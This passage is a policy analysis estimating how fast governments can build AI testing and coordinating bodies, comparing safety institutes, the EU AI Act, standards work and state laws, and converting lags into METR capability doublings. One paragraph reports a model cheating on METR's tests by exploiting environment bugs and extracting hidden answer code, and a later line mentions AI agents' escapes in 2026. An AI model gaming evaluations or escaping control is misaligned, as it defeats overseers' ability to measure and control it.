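The Network's narrower job probably kept the United States in, because officials who disagree about whether to regulate AI can still agree on how to record a test. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris summit's statement and dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. Yet the US institute hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, where the Network also dropped "safety" from its name, and two months later the institute was still claiming credit for founding the Network.

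The drawback was that members moved away from judging risk. In November 2024 they agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment and planned a shared scientific basis for such assessments. In February 2026 they listed as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how a measured ability could lead to real harm. A test score alone isn't enough for a government to decide whether to stop a release. The government also needs an account of what the score means, which members would find hardest to agree on.

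The trade was still worth making, because common methods that the US government rejected would have been of little use for an agreement on AI development. The members can also resume work on risk later, but the United States might not have rejoined if it had left.

### What the Network can and cannot coordinate

The Network gives governments testing methods that experts from ten members have worked on together. Its staff have found each other's mistakes, and they would not have to start from nothing if their governments suddenly needed a joint test. The Network is also one of the few places where American and EU officials discuss the technical details of evaluation.

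The Network has no binding power, so it can't make a developer hand over a model or make a member share its results. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to hold back models from the British testers, even though both governments were members and Britain was the Network's coordinator. When the testers regained access, their minister credited diplomacy outside the Network.

China's absence is a bigger obstacle to any agreement on the pace of AI development. Chinese testers can read the Network's guidance and repeat its published tests, but their government had no part in writing either and has little reason to trust a group in which the US institute says it wants to counter authoritarian influence. Inviting China, though, would make members even more reluctant to share sensitive findings. A separate technical group of American and Chinese testers might be easier to set up, and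 it could borrow the Network's methods and avoid some of its early mistakes.

### Agreements between two governments

Two institutes working together can often do more than the full network of ten. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. About seven months after signing it, they published their joint pre-release test of a Claude model. The Network published its first results the next day, from testing a publicly available model on school maths problems. The British and American institutes each had an agreement with the developer, and they did not have to wait for the other eight members.

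The UK and Canada announced a partnership on AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it in October 2026. According to the text published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026), they will develop compatible security standards and hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and new risks. They will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This sharing goes further than anything the Network has announced, because it gives the two governments a secure way to exchange findings they can't publish. Both countries also have newer agreements with Australia's institute.

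However, the British and Canadian governments promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and gave no dates for either. The Five Eyes channels also exclude most of the Network, including France, Japan and Singapore. Covering all ten members with bilateral agreements would take 45 agreements, and each pair would have to negotiate separately what it could share. That could easily take a small institute more staff time than the testing. Agreements between two allies are a good way to begin joint work within months, but a wider body is still needed to make the results comparable for everyone else.

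## Working out what sped these bodies up and what stalled them

The table below lists the lags in months, rounded to the nearest half month, in order of start date. The sign "≤" means the body had passed the milestone by then, perhaps earlier, and a dash means the milestone does not apply.

| Body or text | Start | Money or legal basis | Head | Staff or experts | Access | First product | Binding power used | Working two years on |
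|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | April 2021 | 39.5 | – | – | – | – | 64 | Still in negotiation |
| UK institute | April 2023 | 0 | 2 | ≤4.5 | ≤9.5 | 13 | None | Yes |
| Harmonised standards | May 2023 | 0 | – | 0 | – | 41 | – | Yes, without a product |
| US institute | November 2023 | ≤11 | 3 | ≤12.5 | ≤12.5 | 12.5 | None | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | 0 | 0 | ≤6.5 | – | 6.5 | – | Yes |
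| AI Office | January 2024 | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | ≤26 | ≤17.5 | 31 | Yes |
| The Network | May 2024 | None | ≤6 | – | None | 6 | – | Yes |
| General-purpose code | July 2024 | 0 | ≤3.5 | ≤3.5 | – | 11.5 | – | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | September 2024 | 11 | More than 16.5 | 16.5 | – | 21.5 if on time | – | Unknown |
| Australian institute | November 2025 | 1 | ≤6 | ≤7.5 | ≤7.5 if the claim holds | 8.5 | None | Due November 2027 |

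The AI Act's 64 months run from the Commission's proposal, and the AI Office's 31 months run from its founding decision. Both periods end with the requests for information of August 2026.

The bodies' first products differed greatly in scope. The Network took six months to publish one model's scores on school maths and other public tests, while the AI Office's first product was a code covering every systemic risk from a general-purpose model. Ranking the bodies by speed would therefore mostly show which had the least to do. Comparing similar bodies is more informative, although even these differ in more than one respect.

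### What extra money bought Britain

The UK and US institutes are the closest match. Their governments announced them in the same week of November 2023, and they published their first pre-release test together. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups them with Japan's institute as technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers.

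The British and American bodies differed most in money. The British taskforce reportedly started with £100 million, while the American institute had $10 million a year and, by October 2024, about a dozen staff. Yet the Americans published a pre-release test 12.5 months after their announcement, and the British took 19. Britain's extra money did not get it to this milestone sooner, but it may have helped the Americans, who could use software and experience that Britain had paid for. The Americans also benefited from working in the developers' home country.

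Money made more difference later. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American one. The American testers may have reported their findings privately, but with less than a third of the UK institute's staff, they could hardly have done as much.

Estimates of the funding gap between the US and British institutes vary, probably because only some count a $10 million loan, spread over two years, that the US institute received from a federal technology fund. With the loan, the US institute has about $15 million this year, and the British institute has almost six times as much. AP's eightfold ratio excludes the loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million a year.

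Both countries also changed their governing party after founding their institutes. Leicht (2024) observed in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that Britain's new Labour government kept most of its predecessor's commitments on AI safety. A change of government therefore doesn't have to stall a body. Leicht thought the American institute was in more danger because the Biden administration had set it up as part of a more contentious policy.

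That prediction was reasonable in December 2024 but proved only partly true. The institute outlived Biden's executive order. It suffered its worst losses in 2026, because of a quarrel between the administration and Anthropic and because security officials wanted more control over testing. According to Hindustan Times, the White House published a national security memo that June that named security officials in its passage on AI threats but left out the institute. The British institute had people close to those who make such decisions. Its interim director from September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

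### Thirteen drafters and a standards committee

The general-purpose code and the harmonised standards do similar jobs for different parts of the AI Act, and both had deadlines. Thirteen experts finished the code in eleven and a half months. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the standards in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The first standard came out in October 2026. It covers only the Act's requirements on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

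The main difference is who had to agree. The code's chairs consulted more than a thousand people but settled the wording themselves. The standards committee's members have to agree on the content, and they come from more than 20 countries and represent companies, researchers, consumers and campaign groups. The committee's presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), gives this search for consensus as one reason for the delay. Another is that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard.

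But the comparison is unfair to the committee in several ways:

- It began before the law was final. Counted from the Act's publication in July 2024, the first standard took 27 months instead of 41.
- It had to write at least five main standards, on subjects from risk management to cyber security, each precise enough for an inspector to check.
- Its standards carry more legal weight than the code, which gives companies no presumption that they comply.
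- It had less to copy. The code's drafters built on what leading developers already did, while parts of the Act had no counterpart in existing international work, according to a post on the newsletter adamleonsmith, which also mentions the standards bodies' limited resources.

The standards bodies then tried a method closer to the code's. In October 2025 their boards asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if the public consultation on a draft went well, the bodies could also skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. They hoped to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

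A year later, this had produced little that anyone could use. In October 2026 the committee was still working on every standard except the one on quality management, which was probably not among the fast-tracked drafts, since the law firm CMS describes those as dealing with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The small group may still meet its target, but it inherited texts that people had argued over for years, and it still had to send them out for comment. A small group probably saves the most time when it writes the first draft.

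Critics quoted by CMS said that the smaller group weakened the principle of consensus, and some of the committee's own drafters expected serious harm to standard-setting. But the older method was not obviously more open. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these organisations develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

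Deadlines only partly explain the pace. The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025 and also the revised one. The Parliament's researchers give the revised deadline as August 2025, and the committee gives it as August 2026. The later date is more likely, because the Commission only revised its request in June 2025. When the standards were late, lawmakers postponed the duties that depended on them. The code's drafters could not expect a similar postponement, because the Commission had refused to move the date for general-purpose models.

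### Frontier AI laws in single states

California passed a law on frontier models much faster than the EU. On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, announced that he would turn the bill into a transparency law for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it 82 days later, on 29 September, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU took about 25.5 months to go from the Parliament's detailed version of the duties for general-purpose AI to the day they applied.

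SB 53 is much narrower than the AI Act, which covers far more uses of AI and gives the Commission stronger powers. SB 53 applies to models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, such as an AI system contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

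California also needed only one legislature and a governor, while the EU needed its Parliament and a council of 27 governments. The difference in breadth probably mattered more, because EU negotiators settled the general-purpose part of the Act in six to twelve months with the same 27 governments involved. A separate EU law on frontier models might have passed fairly quickly, although the votes, translation and preparation period would still have added time.

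New York shows that a narrow bill and a single legislature are not enough to ensure speed. Its RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, deals with frontier developers, but Newsom signed SB 53 first (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). By October 2026, New York and Illinois had both enacted such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in both states. That can only partly explain New York's law, since the state already had a bill in progress.

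Counting from July 2025 also leaves out California's head start. A more demanding bill, SB 1047, had failed earlier. Newsom had then convened a group of experts, and Wiener used their recommendations in the new bill. Developers already had safety frameworks, which many had published because they promised to in Seoul. Anthropic supported the new bill. Winshell reports that technology industry lobbying weakened it, including its safety and liability provisions. Lobbying seems to have changed what the law required more than when it passed, and a stricter bill might have failed as SB 1047 did.

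Passing SB 53 quickly did not give California the capacity to check what companies publish. More than a year after Newsom signed it, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising on which companies such rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also wrote that the state would need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

California began to address this with two laws on AI auditors, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors must register with the state from January 2029, almost 28 months after the signing, and that developers don't have to hire one. Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. If they can meet the new dates, much of the original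 delay was a choice, but otherwise California will just miss the earlier deadlines.

### Did later founders gain from copying?

Several other countries founded institutes after Britain and the United States. The next table lists their dates, their budgets and the joint tests they later worked on. The dates and budgets come mostly from Araujo and colleagues' October 2024 survey.

| Country | Start | Budget | First joint test | Months from start |
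|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Unclear | February 2025, as one of three leaders | 12 |
| Singapore | May 2024, in an existing research centre | $37 million in 2022, later funding unclear | November 2024 | 6 |
| Canada | April 2024, when the government promised the money | C$50 million | February 2025, reviewing responses | ≤10 |
| France | By October 2024 | Unclear | February 2025, supplying test prompts | Unknown |
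| South Korea | Not yet in the October 2024 survey | Unknown | February 2025, supplying translations | Unknown |
| India | Public consultation reported in October 2024 | Unknown | Not in the Network | – |

Staff numbers are even harder to find. The best general guide is a late 2024 estimate by the think tank CSIS, which put the more established institutes at 20 to 30 people. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) is the source for India's entry, and reported that the Indian government had just announced consultations on an institute.

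Singapore gave the role of institute to a research centre that had been funded two years earlier, which helps explain why it looks the quickest. Canada had announced little about its institute by October 2024, but four months later it was judging whether models' answers in Cantonese were acceptable. That is good progress, though Singapore designed and ran the test, and reviewing answers is much easier than testing an unreleased model. Australia had the most to draw on, including British software, published methods and staff who had worked in London, but it took longer than Britain to appoint a head and show that it had technical staff.

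So copying doesn't seem to have made later founders faster overall. It saved them from inventing methods, but methods were rarely what held them up. They still had to find money, recruit people and win developers' trust. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI website, notes that Britain opened an office in San Francisco to be near the engineers it wanted to hire. It also distinguishes access through the ordinary interface from access to a model's inner workings, or to the version before the developer adds safeguards. A new institute can download Britain's testing software in minutes, but it needs developers to grant those deeper kinds of access.

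There may also be a selection effect. The governments that moved first probably cared most, so later ones would have been slower even if copying helped a good deal. In an emergency, a government that had ignored the subject might care as much as Britain did in 2023 and would have much more to copy.

### Which causes fit the most cases

The number of parties who had to agree explains the differences in speed better than anything else. In the faster cases, one British department commissioned the International AI Safety Report, thirteen people wrote the code, and three institutes ran the Network's first test. The slowest steps needed the consent of 193 UN members, a large standards committee or 27 national governments. Having few parties makes speed possible but doesn't guarantee it. The Commission was late with its own guidelines on high-risk systems, and Australia was slow even though only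 its own government had to agree.

Early funding helped Britain hire at once, but Australia had a budget within a month and still took up to six months to appoint a head. Access to the right people seems to have mattered more than money. The UK taskforce took on academics who kept their university posts, the code's chairs were independent experts, and Yoshua Bengio worked on both the code and the science report. Iyer describes the institutes as relatively free of normal bureaucracy, perhaps because they have so little authority. The British taskforce still followed the usual spending controls, so the flexibility that helped it was in how people could work for it. The American institute struggled to find staff and a lasting director, which also suggests that access to people mattered.

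Founders who set up a new body inside an existing agency don't have to create a legal entity, a payroll and a budget. The US institute, the AI Office and Singapore's institute all began this way. NIST also hosted the AI safety consortium, which had about 280 members. In 2026 NIST gave the consortium a new name and six task groups, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency had never published a record of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. The consortium may have done useful work in private, but having a host and many members did not lead to anything outsiders could use.

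Fixed deadlines worked when the people facing them could finish the job themselves and would suffer if they didn't. The British government needed something to show at the Bletchley summit, and companies that had signed the Seoul commitments would have to explain themselves at the Paris summit if they missed the deadline. But the committee members and national governments who fell behind on carrying out the AI Act could blame one another, and the EU gave them more time.

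A leader's personal backing is hard to separate from these other causes, since a leader can provide both money and a deadline, as Rishi Sunak did. Newsom's order on auditors is a clearer case because the laws were already in place and he changed only the dates, but nobody knows yet whether the order will work.

Voluntary terms made these bodies quick to start but often slow to get results. A year passed between the Bletchley testing pledge and the first published pre-release test. A government can act quickly when it already has binding powers, as with the export controls on Anthropic's models. Writing a new law is the slow part, which is an argument for passing broad emergency powers, with safeguards against misuse, before anyone needs them.

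### Is a body that is quick to found also easy to weaken?

The features that helped these bodies start quickly may also have left them fragile. A minister who can create an institute without the legislature's approval can also cut its budget or silence it that way, and companies that can sign a pledge in a day can revise it whenever they like.

The US institute fits well because it has no statute, and the White House could remove a director and stop its reports without asking Congress. The Seoul commitments fit too, because leading companies later weakened their promises on their own. The British institute's access to American models also fits, because one White House office could interrupt it with a request.

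But other cases don't fit. The British institute also lacks a statute, yet it has survived a change of governing party and grown. The International AI Safety Report started quickly and has kept to its timetable. The AI Act went through almost every stage of consent that a law can, yet the EU postponed its high-risk duties before they took effect. The long preparation period may even have made the postponement easier, because opponents had two years to argue for it and nobody was relying on the protection yet.

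A better explanation is that a body is harder to change when more people must agree to the change. The White House removed an American director with one decision, while postponing the high-risk duties took eight months and required the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. A statute therefore gives a body's supporters time to defend it, but doesn't guarantee its survival. A body without a statute can also last for years if successive governments find it useful.

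Leicht argues that governments should have used the first wave of public concern to build, fund and legally protect expert institutes, and left binding rules for later. He writes that institutes arouse less opposition and that their advice would carry weight when the risks became more concrete. Events have partly supported him, since legislators in several countries turned to tougher rules after the incidents of 2026. But legal protection has been hard to get, and neither the British nor the American institute has a statute yet. According to Transformer, the bill in Congress to establish the American institute would also order a study of whether to move it out of NIST.

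The AI Office is the only body that started quickly under an executive decision and then gained a firm legal basis. It could do so because negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act when the Commission founded the office. This is the most useful example for a government that wants both speed and durability, but it depends on having a law nearly finished when the emergency begins.

### Shared causes and missing failures

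Ten cases are too few to separate a dozen possible causes, and these ten are not independent. Most followed the release of ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit, and dealt with the same few developers. They also shared people and tools. Nitarshan Rajkumar advised the British taskforce and then helped write the EU code, and the American testers started with help from the British. A lucky choice of people in London in 2023 could therefore have produced several of the quick results, and a government without those people would learn little from counting each as a separate success.

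Many of the dates are also upper limits taken from the first public report, so a body that publicises its work will look faster than a secretive one. A difference of a month or two between institutes therefore means very little. The gap between the code and the standards is too large for such errors to explain, but its causes remain uncertain because the two tasks were different.

A more serious problem is that bodies that never got going rarely appear in a list like this. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* separates operating institutes from those that governments have only announced, and mentions a Brazilian institute for environmental uses of AI that was announced at the Paris summit. Araujo and colleagues left a Chinese AI safety network out of their main comparison because it seemed to have little government involvement and had published almost nothing about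 its work. Most comparisons of safety institutes would also leave out Australia's earlier advisory body.

Including the failures would lengthen the typical lag and could change the apparent causes. Some of them may also have had early funding, an enthusiastic minister and a host agency. If many did, those features would not explain why Britain's body was quick. Nobody seems to have compiled the failures as carefully as the successes, so the causes that depend on comparing successful founders with each other deserve the least confidence.

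## Estimating how fast a new coordinating body could be built

A lag in months matters because of how far AI moves in that time. The simplest conversion uses the doubling time, which is how long some measure of AI capability takes to double:

number of doublings = lag ÷ doubling time

growth in capability = 2^(number of doublings)

The Network took 26 months to publish its first guidance. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 90-fold in that time (26 ÷ 4 = 6.5 doublings). If it doubles every seven months, it grows about 13-fold (3.7 doublings). The three-month difference in doubling time changes the estimated growth about sevenfold because the difference compounds over the 26 months.

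Both doubling times come from METR, the evaluation group. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that it may have shortened to four months in 2024.

### How METR measures task length

METR calls its measure the time horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this is the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed a given share of the time, usually half. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

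P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon describes task difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of just over two hours, but among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

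By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It regarded time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it was using that summer. In January, METR (2026) had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

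Cheating caused even larger differences. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and, in one task, extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

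The arithmetic here needs only the doubling time, which is more reliable than the horizons because an error that affects every model equally cancels out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a pseudonymous analyst (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

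The choice of starting year matters more. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At 89 days, almost nine doublings fit into the Network's 26 months. A seven-month doubling time is therefore a slow assumption for recent years, and the data allow one shorter than four months.

The pace may also be changing. METR spent eleven weeks, until late October 2026, examining internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, 26 months would contain 13 doublings. But the estimate covers only one company, which removed from the published report most of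 the evidence METR had found most useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, also attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its competitors.

### Why task length is a rough proxy

AI is much better at some kinds of work than others. In a January post on the limits of time horizons as a measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. METR also warned that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work people can hand over to AI, because some tasks need almost perfect reliability and the remaining failures get harder to fix.

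METR's tests also favoured work that software can mark automatically. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on skills used in AI research. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models were still weaker at judgement than at coding.

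Progress on real work is harder to measure, and the companies' own figures are the best available. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If these results fit the type of curve METR uses, the task length at which agents succeeded half the time rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. That implies a doubling time of about five months, which is within the range used here. However, a curve through two points gives only a rough estimate.

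Naam reads the company data less favourably. He estimates that agents complete tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are about 16 minutes long inside OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had expected. An institution that relied on the benchmark trend might therefore prepare for some problems years too early.

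A model that can do tasks ninety times as long isn't ninety times as dangerous either, and a small improvement could matter a great deal if it gave the model the last skill needed for a serious attack. Parts of an institution also go out of date at different rates. A legal right to demand documents works as well for a strong model as for a weak one, but a set of tests can become useless within a year. The number of doublings is most useful for estimating how often a new body would have to rebuild its tests and rethink its thresholds before it was complete.

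### Building the estimate stage by stage

Suppose several governments want a body that tests frontier models for all of them and can require developers to make changes. The table below breaks the work of setting it up into stages and gives a fast and a slow time in months for each, drawn from the record.

| Stage | Fast | Slow | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a mandate with binding powers | 8 | 39.5 | Digital Omnibus; AI Act |
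| Appoint a head | 2 | 6 | UK institute; Australian institute |
| Hire technical staff | 2.5 | 9.5 | UK and US institutes, from the head's appointment |
| Get access to models and run tests | 2.5 | 12.5 | US agreements with developers; Bletchley testing pledge |
| Agree on common test methods | 7.5 | 26 | The Network under British coordination; the Network from its start |
| Write detailed rules for developers | 11.5 | 27 | General-purpose code; first harmonised standard, from the Act's publication |
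| Wait for the powers to take effect | 3 | 24 | California's SB 53; AI Act |
| Order a first change to a model | At least 4 | At least 4 | EU, August to early December 2026 |
| Total, one stage after another | 41 | 148.5 | |

We have only a lower bound for the length of the last stage, because four months after the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models, it had not ordered a change to any of them.

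If the founders completed each stage before starting the next, they would need between about three and a half years and more than twelve. No sensible government would work that way. The EU founded its AI Office while the AI Act was still going through its final votes, so hiring and testing can begin under a temporary arrangement while negotiators settle the law. The work then divides into two tracks:

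- **Technical track.** The body appoints a head, hires staff and starts testing, which takes 7 months in the fast case and 28 in the slow one. Staff from existing institutes agree on common methods at the same time, which takes 7.5 or 26. The track as a whole therefore takes 7.5 to 28 months.
- **Legal track.** Governments agree on the mandate, experts write the rules during the waiting period, and the body then issues its first order. This takes 8 + 11.5 + 4 = 23.5 months in the fast case and 39.5 + 27 + 4 = 70.5 in the slow one.

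The body is complete only when both tracks are, so the estimate is 23.5 to 70.5 months. The slow figure is close to the EU's experience. By early December 2026, 67.5 months after its proposal, the EU had not ordered a change.

Agreeing on the mandate affects the total time more than any other stage. It takes up more than half of the slow estimate and accounts for 31.5 of the 47 months between the slow and fast totals. In the fast estimate, writing the rules takes longest. If experts began writing them while governments were still negotiating the mandate, the fast total would fall to 15.5 months, but the experts might have to redo some work if the mandate changed.

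The next table converts the parallel estimates into doublings, with the growth in task length in brackets.

| What exists at the end | Months | At a four-month doubling time | At a seven-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing by consent, fast | 7.5 | 1.9 (about 4-fold) | 1.1 (about 2-fold) |
| Joint testing by consent, slow | 28 | 7 (128-fold) | 4 (16-fold) |
| Testing with binding power, fast | 23.5 | 5.9 (about 60-fold) | 3.4 (about 10-fold) |
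| Testing with binding power, slow | 70.5 | 17.6 | 10.1 (about 1,100-fold) |

Growth over 17.6 doublings would be about 200,000-fold, which is too far beyond what METR can measure to mean much. But it does show that a body built at the pace of the AI Act would end up supervising a different technology from the one it was designed for.

The fast estimate is optimistic because it combines the best performances of several bodies, and no single body came close to matching all of them. The eight months for the mandate come from amending an existing law in a way that most large companies wanted. No government in the record has given a new international body power over domestic AI developers. The EU's members had already given it much of their authority to make laws on products, but the United States and China have no such arrangement. For a body that included either country, the slow figure has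 no real upper limit.

### The argument that institutions are too slow

The pessimistic reading of the record is that governments can't build institutions fast enough for a rapid transition. If several governments began building a body in December 2026, it would issue its first order in late 2028 on the fast estimate. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, sees a substantial chance, though below 50%, that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He thinks a plan that needs longer than that is not a good one.

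Even a body that only collects evidence can fall behind. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), who lead the International AI Safety Report, admit that one edition a year could not keep up with the pace of change. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments' views of AI keep changing during negotiations, so a deal that begins with deepfakes and copyright may have to deal with military advantage by the end. He notes that the AI Act nearly failed when AI became politically important and heads of government took over from technical officials.

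However, slow institutions can adapt. Bengio and his colleagues responded to their problem by publishing a shorter update between the annual editions instead of founding a new body. A coordinating body could likewise start with joint testing, which takes 7.5 months on the fast estimate, and acquire binding power later. Mowshowitz himself thinks plans must also work if the decisive events come after 2027, and he notes that companies or governments could slow development. If they did, an institution that would otherwise be too slow might be fast enough.

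### The argument that governments have barely tried

A more hopeful reading is that the lags are mostly due to few people with power having made this work a priority. The American institute received $10 million a year, and the Network had no staff of its own. But when a British prime minister took a personal interest, his government built a testing team in nine and a half months.

There is good evidence that governments haven't taken AI very seriously. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the think tank Chatham House, describes AI as still a peripheral concern for decision-makers. Leicht points to an American export framework that sorted countries into tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access to advanced chips. He would have expected India and the EU to bargain hard over their places, and takes their weak response as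 a sign that their diplomats did not understand what was at stake.

But more attention doesn't speed up every stage. A determined government can shorten recruitment or bring a body's powers into force sooner. Rival governments may find it harder to agree when they care more, because each has more to lose by accepting inspection. Leicht observes that the United States and China are starting to guard their leading models as strategic assets, and that a serious inspector would need access to those models or to how companies train them. The White House took a much closer interest in the American institute in 2026, and the institute then published less.

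Halving every stage of the slow legal track except the mandate would reduce the total from 70.5 months to 55, while halving only the mandate would reduce it to about 51. Money and attention can save a lot of time, but quicker agreement on the mandate would save more, and greater rivalry could delay that agreement.

### The argument that a real transition would be different

Others doubt that the record is relevant at all, because it comes from fairly calm years in which officials did most of the work without AI. In a rapid transition, governments would be reacting to crises and would have much better AI to help them.

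Wilkinson and colleagues make the strongest case about crises, arguing that international rules rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a disaster that makes inaction unacceptable. The Chernobyl accident led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and new rules for banks. In a crisis, leaders decide faster and find it harder to block one another. If so, the 39.5 months the EU took to adopt the AI Act could be a poor guide to how long an agreement would take after a serious AI disaster.

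AI could also save time on stages that involve a lot of reading and writing. The experts who drafted the EU's general-purpose code handled hundreds of submissions in each round, which AI could sort in hours. But the help would be uneven. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25% of the time at writing code for running its models. METR's findings are more relevant because it asked models to design new evaluations, which is the main work of a testing body. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the results useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. AI's help may therefore improve quickly, but it will do little to persuade a government to accept an inspector.

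The record does include a mild crisis, the escapes by AI agents in 2026. The United States, Australia and the EU all reacted within months, but through existing governments or institutions, and by early December nobody had created a new international body. A worse disaster might have a larger effect, though it could also produce a bad agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning, and Leicht adds the Treaty of Versailles, where public anger overrode expert advice.

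### Should anyone build before the politics change?

Leicht draws a stronger conclusion from this history, that attempts to create international AI institutions are close to hopeless until political incentives shift. After the First World War, the major naval powers continued an expensive arms race until 1922, when they signed the Washington Naval Treaty because Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. A well-designed proposal would not have persuaded them earlier. He recommends preparing narrow agreements that leaders can use at a crisis summit, and helping officials in countries such as Switzerland and India understand AI beforehand. His best model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one risk from one country and won the support of China and Russia, although it did not last.

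The main reply is that waiting for a crisis may mean starting too late. Karnofsky (*AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) accepts that it is hard to regulate risks that don't exist yet. But he argues that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits, so waiting until experts can describe a risk rigorously could mean waiting until the danger is already too high. Wilkinson and colleagues find that responses to past crises worked best when governments could use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. They want safety institutes to have formal crisis duties, triggered by conditions defined in advance.

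These positions are closer than they look, because Leicht objects mainly to negotiating a broad international mandate now, and most of the other stages don't require one. National institutes can hire testers and practise joint evaluations while lawyers draft rules that a future body could adopt. If the rules were ready when governments wanted an agreement, the fast legal track would take 8 + 3 + 4 = 15 months instead of 23.5. The preparation could be wasted, since nobody knows which crisis will come, and rules for cyber attacks may be of little use after an engineered pandemic. But wasting that work would do far less harm than an eight-and-a-half-month delay in an emergency.

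### Errors that distort the estimate

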